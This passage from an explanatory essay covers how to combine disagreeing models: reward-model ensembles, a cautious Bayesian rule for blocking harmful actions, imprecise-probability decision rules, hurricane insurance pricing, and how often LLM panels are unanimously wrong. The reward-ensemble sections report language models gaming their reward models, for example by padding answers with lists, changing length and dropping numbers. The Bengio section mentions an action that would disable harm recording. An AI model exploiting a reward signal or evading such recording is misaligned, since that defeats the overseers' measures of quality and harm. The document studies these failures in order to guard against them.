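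The cautious rules also helped in reinforcement learning, but they prevented overoptimization completely only when combined with a small penalty for drifting away from the original language model. A single reward model required a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality. The variance between the reward models helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the language model was trained on the mean reward, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had moved the language model toward answers on which the reward models disagreed.

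Taking the minimum works as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. Eisenstein and colleagues showed how easily that condition fails. They used real human preferences and built more varied ensembles of five members, each pretrained (the long first stage of training on general text) with a different random seed. On a summarization task, answers chosen by the mean of such an ensemble beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The variety of the members seemed to matter more than the rule for combining their scores, since differences between rules were small. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The minimum was worse overall, although it came out slightly ahead with smaller reward models on the summarization task.

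Some errors survived even in the varied ensembles. After training for helpfulness, about 50% of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data, where preferred and rejected answers had lists equally often. Some summaries doubled in length, while those trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, which avoided getting them wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues demonstrated these failures with the mean. Only three of the five members pushed the share of lists as high as 50% on their own, so using the minimum might have reduced the number of lists, but it couldn't have done much about habits that every member rewarded.

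Research since then has made the relationship between the rules clearer without giving the minimum a general victory. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

where the average runs over the possible rewards $r$ and $\beta$ sets the degree of pessimism. As $\beta$ grows, the result approaches the mean, and as it shrinks toward zero, the result approaches the minimum. Cutting off the formula's expansion after two terms gives the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, so a penalty of 0.5 corresponds to $\beta = 1$. For answer A, the full formula with $\beta = 1$ gives 3.10, which lies between the minimum and the mean, while the shortened version gives the 1.56 in the table. The variance penalty is thus a good approximation when the members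 nearly agree and a poor one for a serious split. The choice between the rules is a matter of degree, and a designer can pick a point between the mean and the minimum.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), an August 2026 preprint, found little practical difference between rules for combining judges' scores. Five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Picking the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 10% of the problems, and no other rule, including the minimum and a variance penalty, beat that by more than one problem. The test is weak because the model that wrote the answers was tiny and got only 3% of them right, so the judges often had no correct answer to choose. Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error shared by all the judges can't be detected from their scores alone, whether the scores are combined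 by the minimum or the mean.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives some theoretical support for using the mean. It argues that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward, improvements in its score carry over to real quality, and that averaging several training runs can bring it closer. Averaging helps only to the extent that the runs make different mistakes. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes language models that train on an ensemble's mean and quickly find answers that fool some members but not all, which is the failure that the minimum should prevent. Its main finding, however, is evidence against another form of caution: the more conservative the first stage of training was, on a fixed dataset, the more reward hacking appeared when the model later trained on its own new answers.

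Being cautious about every disagreement also lowers the scores of good answers that the models happen to disagree about. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) penalizes unfamiliar answers instead. Its method checks whether each word or word fragment in an answer is possible at that point, given the reward model's training data. In the paper's tests, the reward model picked the better of two answers 75.9% of the time when the answers passed this check, but only 58.1% of the time when they didn't. The method gives unfamiliar words or fragments the lowest possible value and doesn't change the values of the others. Unlike taking the ensemble's minimum score, this can penalize an answer that every model overrates, provided the answer is also unfamiliar.

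### The most cautious plausible theory

A plain worst-case rule gives a poor model as much influence as a good one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a version that considers only the models that are still credible. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is harmful, the member who is right may be outvoted. If it instead acts on the highest probability of harm that any member gives, that probability is at least as high as the one given by the member who is right.

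Real theories are not equally credible, so Bengio and colleagues start with a probability for each theory and update it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. They then rank the theories from most to least probable. The theory in place $n$, with probability $P_n$, stays on the list if

$$P_n \ge \alpha\,(P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n),$$

where $\alpha$ is a cutoff between 0 and 1. The estimate of harm is the highest probability of harm among the theories on the list, and the system blocks the action if this estimate exceeds a set limit.

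In the drug example, let the three members stand for theories that put the probability of harm at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the data so far give these theories probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The third theory stays only if $\alpha$ is at most 0.1, and the second only if $\alpha$ is at most 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.

| Cutoff $\alpha$ | Theories on the list | Estimate of harm | Decision if the limit is 0.3 |
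|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | All three | 0.8 | Block |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.33 | Two | 0.2 | Allow |
| Above 0.33 | One | 0.1 | Allow |

A cutoff of 0.2 lets the patient take a combination that has an 80% chance of harming her if the third theory is right, while a cutoff of 0.05 denies her a useful treatment if the first is right. The average chance of harm across the theories, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.2, so a system that used the average would also allow the drugs.

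If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true theory stays on the list forever and the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm. The proof uses the fact that data generated by the true theory have at most a $\delta$ chance of ever pushing its probability below $\delta$ times its initial value. The guarantee holds even if the data are not independent, for example because the system's own actions influence what it observes next.

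This approach can preserve a warning that no amount of past data would support. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm happens with one that predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well. If an action would disable the recording, only the first theory may predict harm from it. Averaging the predictions would dilute that warning, but a small enough cutoff keeps both theories under consideration, so the system can block the action.

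The guarantee requires very small cutoffs when there are many theories. Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simple game with ten possible actions, in which an agent collects rewards but dies if a reward is too large. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines the average rewards, so there are 1,024 theories, which all start with equal probability. Being 95% sure of never underestimating the harm requires a cutoff $\alpha$ below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

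Over 10,000 games per setting, a cutoff near zero led the system to block almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a cutoff near 1, the list contained little besides the most probable theory, so the system rarely blocked anything and the agent died often. At these high cutoffs, the system usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a true 50% chance of causing death. At intermediate cutoffs, the cautious rule did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious rule to the average at a cutoff that leaves the agent free to act.

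The limit on acceptable harm matters as much as the cutoff. Even a version of the system that knew the true theory lost many agents when it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of death. A game lasts up to 25 actions, and taking a 10% risk on all 25 gives a 93% chance of dying. A panel that answers thousands of drug questions has the same problem, since a limit that sounds strict for one patient can still permit many injuries.

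The rule can be far too cautious, because some theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues leave this as an open problem. One possible remedy is a mentor who shows the system which actions are harmless. In a panel that weights its models by past accuracy, one model might flag every drug pair as dangerous. A plain worst-case rule would then block every pair forever. With a plausibility cutoff, the model's false warnings would gradually lower its weight until it was excluded, but only if someone found out that the pairs were safe. The system would never produce that evidence itself if it blocked every pair the model flagged.

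## Reporting the range and letting the stakes set the caution

A panel that always gives its most cautious member's answer is equally cautious with everyone who asks. For one patient, the second drug is a mild painkiller she could easily skip, and for another it is the only treatment for a dangerous infection. Both ask the same question, and the panel may have no way to tell them apart. The fifth fallback is to report the whole range of the panel's answers, "between 0.2 and 0.9", and let someone who knows the stakes decide how cautious to be.

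A single number also hides how much the members disagree. Members at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 have the same mean, 0.633, as members at 0.64, 0.63 and 0.63, but a phone call to a pharmacist seems much more worthwhile in the first case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) makes a similar point with two coins. One has landed heads on about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has tossed the other, which may be biased. The probability of heads could reasonably be 0.5 for both, but there is much evidence for that figure only for the first coin. A set of probabilities can show the difference, because it would contain only 0.5 for the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the second.

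Pooling into one number can even contradict an assumption that all the members share. Suppose one member gives each of two side effects a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both treat the side effects as independent. The probability of both occurring is then 1/9 for the first member and 4/9 for the second, which average 5/18. The averaged probability of each side effect is 1/2, so independence would require 1/4. The averages therefore imply that the side effects are linked, although they are independent in both members.

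### Maximin and minimax regret

Standard decision theory needs one probability for each outcome, so a user with a range needs another rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the best-known one an axiomatic basis. For each option, calculate the expected utility under every probability in the set and keep the lowest. Then choose the option whose lowest value is highest:

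$$\max_f \; \min_{p \in C} \; \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)],$$

where $f$ is an option, $u$ measures how good its results are and $C$ is the set of probabilities.

Maximin can explain choices that no single probability distribution can. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. Maximin allows both because it compares the lowest possible chance of winning each bet, which is 1/3 for red against 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" against 1/3 for "red or yellow".

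Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if following this rule. The most distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, is that the person likes a mixture of two equally attractive options at least as much as either one. The theorem derives the set of probabilities from the person's own preferences, so it doesn't show that a panel's range is the right set to use.

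In the drug example, let the harm from taking a dangerous combination be 1 and the harm from going without a safe one be $L$. If $p$ is the probability that the combination is safe, taking it has an expected loss of $1-p$ and going without has an expected loss of $Lp$. If $p$ ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, the highest expected loss is 0.8 for taking the drugs and $0.9L$ for going without. Under maximin, the patient should therefore take the drugs if $L$ is above about 0.89.

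*Minimax regret* is a less pessimistic rule that picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's expected loss and that of the best option under the same probability. The greatest regret from taking the drugs is $0.8 - 0.2L$, at $p$ = 0.2, and the greatest from going without is $0.9L - 0.1$, at $p$ = 0.9. The two are equal when $L$ is 0.82, which is also the threshold for a patient who acts on 0.55, the midpoint of the range. With two options and a yes-or-no question, minimax regret always gives the same choice as acting on the midpoint.

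| Rule | Take the drugs if $L$ is above |
|---|---|
| Act on the mean, 0.633 | 0.58 |
| Minimax regret | 0.82 |
| Maximin | 0.89 |
| Act on the most cautious member's 0.2 | 4 |

Maximin over the range is much less restrictive than acting on 0.2, because it compares the worst case for each option. Acting on 0.2 means assuming the highest danger from taking the drugs and the lowest danger from going without them.

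Often the patient doesn't need any of these rules. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes choices that are at least as good under every probability in the set from choices that require a rule like maximin. Taking the drugs is better across the whole range if $L$ is above 4, and going without is better if $L$ is below 0.11. In either case, the models' disagreement doesn't change what the patient should do.

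Maximin has a known problem with decisions taken one at a time. Suppose one bet wins \$15 if the drugs are safe and loses \$10 if they aren't, and a second bet has the opposite terms. At the worst ends of the range, the bets have expected values of −\$5 and −\$7.50, so a person who considers each alone declines both. Taking both would have guaranteed \$5. Elga has argued from bets like these that a rational person needs sharp probabilities. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga doesn't establish this. A system that handles each question separately is still exposed to the problem, whatever is true of an ideally rational person.

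### When the output must be one number

Sometimes the system has to state a single probability, even though its designer thinks the truth could lie anywhere in the range. If the true probability is $p$ and the system states $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

For any fixed $q$, the left side is linear in $p$, so the worst case is always at one end of the range. With a range of 0.2 to 0.9, the worst case is $p = 0.9$ for forecasts below 0.5 and $p = 0.2$ for forecasts above it, so moving either kind of forecast toward 0.5 improves its worst case. The forecast with the best worst case is therefore 0.5, which has an expected score of 0.25 whatever $p$ is.

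The best possible forecast is $p$ itself, which has an expected score of $p(1-p)$, so the regret of forecasting $q$ is $(q-p)^2$. The maximum regret is smallest when $q$ is the midpoint of the range, 0.55.

| Forecast | Worst expected score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, the most cautious member | 0.580 | 0.490 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| 0.55 | 0.283 | 0.123 |
| 0.633, the mean | 0.348 | 0.188 |

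Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove a general version of the first result. Under fairly broad conditions, guarding against the worst expected score means stating the probability in the set with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that they adapt to the scoring rule. For the Brier score, this entropy is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it is highest at the value nearest 0.5. If the range is 0.6 to 0.9, maximizing entropy gives 0.6, the least confident value, while minimax regret gives 0.75.

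The first rule can throw away a lot of information. It gives 0.5 for any range that includes 0.5, even one from 0.01 to 0.51, for which minimax regret gives 0.26. Someone who sees only the 0.5 can't tell that most of that range is below 0.5, and the system misses any better score it could have received with a forecast further from 0.5. Grünwald and Dawid consider regret the more natural target in many statistical problems, though they neither endorse nor reject the minimax approach in general. Minimax regret also has a weakness, which is that it ignores the members between the two extremes, just as measuring a split by its range does.

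### The confidence approach

Both rules treat the set of probabilities as given, but a designer still has to decide how wide to make it. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2020), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, let the width depend on the decision. They adapt a theory by Brian Hill, called the confidence approach, to collections of scientific models. It has five steps:

1. Build a series of nested sets of probabilities, from a single value to a wide range. In the drug example, the sets could be 0.9 alone, 0.8 to 0.9, and 0.2 to 0.9.
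2. Assign each set a level of confidence, such as low, medium or high. A wider set can't have a lower level than a narrower set inside it, because a wider claim is easier to satisfy.
3. Rate the stakes of the decision, for example from 0 to 1 according to its worst possible outcome.
4. Use a "cautiousness" function to find the level of confidence that these stakes require. The function expresses the decision-maker's attitude to uncertainty and stays the same from one decision to the next.
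5. Take the narrowest set at that level and apply a rule such as maximin to it.

If the three drug sets have low, medium and high confidence, a user deciding whether to take the drugs would use a probability of danger of 0.1 when little is at stake, 0.2 for a moderately important decision and 0.8 for a grave one. A larger potential loss therefore makes the bad outcome count for more and also brings in higher estimates of its probability.

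The confidence levels are supposed to reflect a standard of evidence that applies across decisions, not just a ranking within one panel. If all three members are poor at pharmacology, even their widest range may deserve only medium confidence. A decision that requires high confidence would then need a wider one.

### Pricing hurricane insurance

Roussos and colleagues took their main case from work with scientists at a large insurance company. Insurers buy hurricane landfall probabilities from modelling firms because destructive hurricanes are too rare for ordinary accident statistics. Risk Management Solutions, a leading firm, combines 13 models in a weighted average, though some of them rest on incompatible views of the Atlantic climate. The weights come from tests against past storms, but the main US record contains only about 300, and experts disagree about how to score such tests. Insurers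 who distrust the average told Roussos and colleagues that they sometimes inflate it by a factor that managers choose ad hoc.

The worked example uses ten invented models and a single contract, which pays \$100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021. The insurer must hold \$100,000 in reserve at an annual cost of 5%, so the lowest viable price is \$5,000 plus the expected payout. The models, in order of their test scores, give these probabilities of a strike:

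| Model | Probability | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0070 | 23.7% |
| 2 | 0.0071 | 20.7% |
| 3 | 0.0068 | 15.8% |
| 4 | 0.0074 | 11.6% |
| 5 | 0.0076 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 0.0061 | 7.3% |
| 7 | 0.0083 | 3.2% |
| 8 | 0.0086 | 3.0% |
| 9 | 0.0091 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.0092 | 1.6% |

The weighted average is 0.0072, for a price of \$5,720. An underwriter who doubles the probability to be safe arrives at \$6,440.

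For the confidence approach, the insurer starts with the best model's 0.0070 and widens the range by adding one model at a time. It first plans to give low confidence to ranges built from up to four models, medium to those from five to seven, and high to those from eight to ten. But the modellers doubt model 8, which was built for another region, and don't want a high-confidence range to depend on it. So the insurer moves the eight-model range to medium, and high confidence then requires at least nine models.

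The insurer rates its stakes at 0.75 because this contract is its entire business but no lives depend on it. Its cautiousness function requires low confidence for stakes below 0.6, medium from 0.6 to 0.9 and high above that. It therefore uses the narrowest medium-confidence range, 0.0068 to 0.0076, and maximin selects 0.0076, the worst value in that range for an insurer. The resulting price is \$5,760, which is 0.7% more than the price from the average and 10.5% less than the price from doubling. If 20 such contracts share the cost of the reserve, the prices fall to \$970 for the average, \$1,010 for the confidence approach and \$1,690 for doubling.

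The same formula gives the single-contract price at the other two levels:

| Confidence required | Models used | Range | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0.0070 | \$5,700 |
| Medium | 1–5 | 0.0068–0.0076 | \$5,760 |
| High | 1–9 | 0.0061–0.0091 | \$5,910 |

At low stakes, the approach is slightly less cautious than averaging because it relies only on the best model. The insurer's doubts about model 8 don't affect its actual price. They would raise the price only at high stakes, from \$5,860 to \$5,910.

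Roussos and colleagues conclude that ad hoc adjustments are "not cost-effective". The example doesn't establish that, because the numbers are invented and the prices aren't compared with real claims. Doubling is also a weak rule to compare against. Raising the average probability by about 6% would give almost the same price as the confidence approach, but that approach offers a reason for choosing 6% instead of 100% and a way to choose consistently next time.

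### Leaving the range to the reader

A product can show users the disagreement and let them decide what to make of it. Perplexity's Model Council comes close to this by summarizing where several models agree and differ. According to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*, Perplexity launched it on February 5, 2026, for Max subscribers on the web, and users can open each model's full response. The full responses matter because a summary written by another model can hide a dissent, just as an average does. Microsoft has a feature of the same name in Copilot's Researcher, an agent that can generate several research reports for the same query.

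Duke University's *Using an AI council to improve reasoning verification and decision making* (2026) describes such councils as a way to bring out disagreement and uncertainty so that people can judge better, and to organize expertise without replacing it. This suits a pharmacist, who could read the third model's objection and recognize whether the interaction it describes is real. A patient would learn that one model objects, but she may not know how reliable that model is on drug interactions. To apply the confidence approach, she would also need the models' track records, or at least a grade for each range.

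### Three objections

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg themselves raise the complaint, in *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, that wide ranges are uninformative. If three weather services put the chance of rain at 30%, 50% and 80%, a person who prepares for the whole range will always carry an umbrella. They suggest using narrower ranges for less important decisions like this one, since getting wet is rarely a disaster. A wide range can also be enough to decide on, as it is for the patients whose best choice is the same at 0.2 and at 0.9. The complaint still applies to grave decisions where the best choice differs between the two ends of the range. In those cases, maximin may well lead everyone to avoid the risk, which returns the user to a worst-case rule.

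The width of a range is also an imperfect guide to how much anyone knows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other produce a wide range, even though there is clearly evidence. A narrow range can mislead in the opposite way if all the models leave out the same possibility. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses expert judgement to allow for this. It calls some ranges that cover 5–95% of its model results only "likely", meaning a probability above 66%, when the models alone would suggest at least 90%. Roussos and colleagues would rather report both claims, giving the stronger one (at least 90%) medium confidence and the weaker one (above 66%) high confidence.

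Another objection is that one poor model can stretch the range. Ranking the models by quality keeps a poor one out of the narrow ranges but not the wide ones. Suppose model 9 in the hurricane example had given 0.05 instead of 0.0091. The average price would rise from \$5,720 to \$5,790 and the medium-confidence price would stay at \$5,760, but the high-confidence price would jump from \$5,910 to \$10,000. Model 9, with a weight of 1.7%, would then set the price for the most important decisions. A designer can exclude such a model in advance, much as Bengio and colleagues drop theories that have become too improbable, but this requires good evidence that the model is poor.

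Such evidence is often scarce. Roussos and colleagues criticize weighted averages for relying on unreliable test scores, but their own example uses those scores to rank the models. Their partial answer is that they need only the order of the models, not the exact weights. If even the order is doubtful, they suggest adding models by how close their results are to the best one's, which happens to give the same order in their example. But closeness isn't a sign of quality. In the drug panel, this method would always add the lone dissenting model last, even if it had the best record on drug interactions after the model at the centre. If no model stands out as best and no statistical method seems defensible, they would use only the full range, with low confidence.

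The remaining objection is that someone must still choose the confidence level. In the hurricane example, the stakes of 0.75 and the cut-offs at 0.6 and 0.9 are judgements, and different ones could have put the price anywhere from \$5,700 to \$5,910. Roussos and colleagues accept that cautiousness is subjective, but reply that every method involves such a choice, and that their method makes the choice explicit and leaves it to the people responsible for the decision. An insurer can make the choice through company policy, and a government can open it to public debate.

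This is a good reply when such a person exists. A patient at home is the right person to judge how much she needs the second drug, but probably not how much confidence a set of language models deserves. The designer can rate how reliable the ranges are, and the patient can judge what is at stake for her. If a system blocks prescriptions automatically, there is nobody to ask, so its designer has to set both the reliability ratings and the stakes in advance.

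## Whether agreement shows that an answer is right

A fallback takes effect only when the models disagree, however carefully a designer sets the stakes. If all three models in the drug example gave 0.9 because they relied on the same outdated source, the patient would get a confident "yes" under any of the five rules.

A fallback therefore helps only if split answers are much less reliable than agreed ones. If the members agree on a share $c$ of the questions, their agreed answers are right with probability $A$, and the most common answer to the other questions is right with probability $S$, the panel's error rate is

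$$c\,(1-A) + (1-c)(1-S).$$

A fallback can reduce only the second term. If $S$ is close to $A$, abstaining when the models split mostly discards right answers. If $A$ is low, many wrong answers get past the fallback because the models agree on them. So the dispute over what agreement proves is largely about the values of $A$ and $S$, which vary a lot between panels and subjects.

### Agreed and split answers on seven benchmarks

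Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often four models are right when they agree. The models were Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each from a different developer. Each model answered every problem once without seeing the others' work. Five of the seven benchmarks were mathematical: GSM8K (1,319 problems), MATH-500 (500), OlympiadBench (674), and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition (30 each). The other two were GPQA-Diamond (198 science questions) and a sample of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question.

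Liu reports the panel's overall accuracy, how often all four members agreed, and how often they were right when they did. These figures also give the accuracy when they disagreed. On MATH-500, the most common answer was right on 95.6% of all problems. All four members agreed on 85.0% of problems and were right on 99.5% of those, or 84.6% of all problems. The other 11.0% that the panel got right came from the 15.0% on which members disagreed, so the most common answer was right on about 74% of those.

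| Benchmark | All four agree | Right when all agree | Most common answer right on splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.5% | 98.5% | 80% |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 74% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 92.5% | 52% |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 100% | 55% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 100% | 29% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 13.1% | 76.9% | 31% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 70.2% | 23% |

Agreed answers were more reliable than split ones on every benchmark, usually by a wide margin. The two perfect scores are weak evidence because they cover only 16 problems. A panel with a true accuracy of 83% would get all 16 right about 5% of the time.

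But many of the split answers were right. A system that abstained on every split in MATH-500 would withhold 75 answers, about 55 of them right and about 20 wrong. By Chow's rule, abstaining is worthwhile only if a missing answer is less than about 0.27 times as bad as a wrong one. On OlympiadBench, the same policy would withhold 314 answers, about half of them right.

The most common answer is also more likely to be right when more members agree on it. Liu gives figures for at least three members agreeing, so 3–1 votes can be separated from weaker splits. On MATH-500, the most common answer was right about 89% of the time in 3–1 votes and about 48% in weaker splits. On OlympiadBench, the figures are 78% and 34%. Abstaining only when fewer than three members agree, rather than whenever any member disagrees, would withhold 29 answers on MATH-500 instead of 75, but would let through about seven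 errors instead of two.

A high value of $A$ doesn't guarantee that a fallback will catch most errors. On GSM8K, agreed answers were right 98.5% of the time, but agreement was so common that about half of the panel's errors were unanimous. Even a perfect fallback could have removed only the other half, compared with about nine in ten errors on MATH-500.

When the panel agreed unanimously on an MMLU-Pro question, it was right only 70.2% of the time. No rule based on these four votes can do better, because unanimity is the strictest level of agreement. Liu attributes the unanimous errors partly to the multiple-choice format, since models choosing among the same few options will sometimes pick the same wrong one.

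Some of the unanimous errors may be grading mistakes. Liu inspected all six on GPQA-Diamond and found that the grading program had rejected two right answers because of their form. Correcting those raises the accuracy of unanimous answers from 20 out of 26 to 22 out of 26, or 85%. In a third case, all four models gave an enthalpy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. The other three look like real shared mistakes, such as the same faulty assumption about how to count a particle's revolutions in an accelerator. The panel's overall accuracy of 37% on GPQA-Diamond and 46% on MMLU-Pro is also surprisingly low for models this strong, so grading problems may have lowered the MMLU-Pro ceiling too.

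Agreement also went with higher pass rates in programming. Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on a shared set of inputs. When all four programs agreed, they passed the final tests on 95.2% of the problems. On the 17 problems where the programs did not all agree, the pass rate was 52.9%.

### The chance that everyone makes the same mistake

Liu also derives a formula for how often a panel will agree on a wrong answer. The model behind it has three steps:

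1. Each question has its own difficulty, which fixes the probability $p$ that a member answers it correctly. Across questions, $p$ follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) whose mean is the members' average accuracy $a$.
2. The more $p$ varies between questions, the more the members' errors coincide, because a hard question defeats several of them at once. The spread is set so that the correlation between two members' errors equals a measured value $\rho$.
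3. A member that is wrong gives one particular tempting wrong answer with probability $s$, and otherwise gives a wrong answer of its own.

All $M$ members agree on a wrong answer if they are all wrong and all give the tempting one. The probability of this is

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

For four members with an accuracy of 0.7, an error correlation of 0.3 and a shared-error rate $s$ of 0.5, $k$ is 2.33 and the four factors are 0.30, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.69. The first factor is the probability that one member is wrong, and each later factor is the probability that another member is wrong given that all the previous ones are. The factors rise because each error is evidence that the question is hard. Their product is 0.066, and multiplying it by $0.5^4$ gives 0.0041.

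If the errors were independent, every factor would be 0.3 and the result would be 0.0005, about an eighth of the value with correlated errors. Correlation also makes the models right together more often, so all four are right on 40% of questions instead of 24%. With both effects, errors rise from 0.2% to 1.0% of unanimous answers.

Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.47 for panels of models from different developers, which raises the 0.0041 in the example to 0.0071. The average for repeated samples from one model was 0.68, which gives 0.0114. The shared-error rate $s$ can matter even more because the formula raises it to the fourth power. Increasing $s$ from 0.5 to 0.8 at the original correlation of 0.3 gives 0.027.

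Liu took $a$, $\rho$ and the pattern of wrong answers from each benchmark and compared the formula's predictions with the panel's results. The predicted rate of unanimous errors was off by 0.9 percentage points on average. To get this close, Liu had to allow for several tempting wrong answers instead of one. With only one, the formula predicted unanimous errors on 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, but the actual figure was 14%.

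Liu concludes that shared errors are close to zero in competition mathematics and more common in science. The data only partly support this. The panel was unanimously wrong on 4.0% of OlympiadBench problems, where the formula had predicted 2.2%, and on 3.0% of GPQA-Diamond questions. Among the answers the panel agreed on, however, errors were more common in science, at 23% on GPQA-Diamond compared with 7.5% on OlympiadBench.

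Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) provide separate support for the beta distribution in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They studied panels that judge which of two answers is better, with each panel made by sampling one model several times. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, estimates of panel accuracy that assumed independence were off by a median of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 points for estimates that used the measured correlation and a beta distribution.

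Errors were very highly correlated, with coefficients from 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and from 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, when a member with a 30% error rate is wrong, a second sample is also wrong about 97% of the time. Agreement between such samples is hardly more informative than a single answer. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent.

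### How alike different models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested on a much larger scale whether a panel of different models would avoid most shared errors. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard from Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

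When both models in a pair got a question on Helm wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One pair on Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

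Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors, but how much depends on the dataset. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on errors was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. On Helm, it was only 2.2 points higher for models from the same company, but about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. More accurate models chose the same wrong answers more often even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

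When a designer replaces weak panel members with strong ones, the new members make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of the remaining errors may be shared. A fallback triggered by disagreement won't catch those. Part of the effect could come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, the best models will agree on the right answer, and Kim and colleagues' method will count it as a shared error.

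In Liu's formula, two wrong members give the same tempting answer with probability $s^2$. If $s^2$ is 0.6, as on Helm, $s^4$ is 0.36, and the example panel would be unanimously wrong on 2.4% of questions instead of 0.41%, so about one in eighteen of its unanimous answers would be wrong. This estimate is rough because it assumes a single tempting answer per question.

### Agreement that discussion or shared evidence produces

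Agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right if the system has pushed its members to agree. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies a medical system that samples eight answers from one small model, Qwen3-8B. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and samples again. It keeps repeating this until all eight answers agree or eight rounds have passed.

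They scored each possible warning sign by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the final level of agreement scored 0.512. A measure that combined 34 features of how the consensus formed, such as how long a minority answer survived, scored 0.696.

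The 0.512 for final agreement is not very surprising, because the system stops as soon as everyone agrees, and so nearly all questions end with the same level of agreement. Its instructions also tell the model to converge. Agreement in the first round is a fairer comparison and scored 0.677, so the other features added only about 0.02. A designer can get most of the benefit by recording the first vote before discussion begins. The error rate was 13.4% when the samples agreed at once and 58.2% when they took until the fourth round.

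Of 746 immediately unanimous answers, 100 were wrong. To find them, Wang and colleagues searched for evidence against each unanimous answer, showed it to the model and sampled eight new answers. The new majority answer differed from the original for 14.0% of the wrong answers and 4.2% of the right ones. Showing the model irrelevant documents changed almost no answers, so the content of the evidence seems to have caused the changes.

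This test gives some information about whether an answer is right, but right answers far outnumber wrong ones. The model abandoned about 14 wrong answers and 27 right ones, so a system that abstained whenever the majority changed would lose about two right answers for each error it caught. A finer score, which also measures whether the samples' reasons support one another, had an AUROC of 0.685. With a cut-off that Wang and colleagues designed to keep errors below 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and was wrong on 9.0% of the ones it answered. About four in five of the answers it withheld were right.

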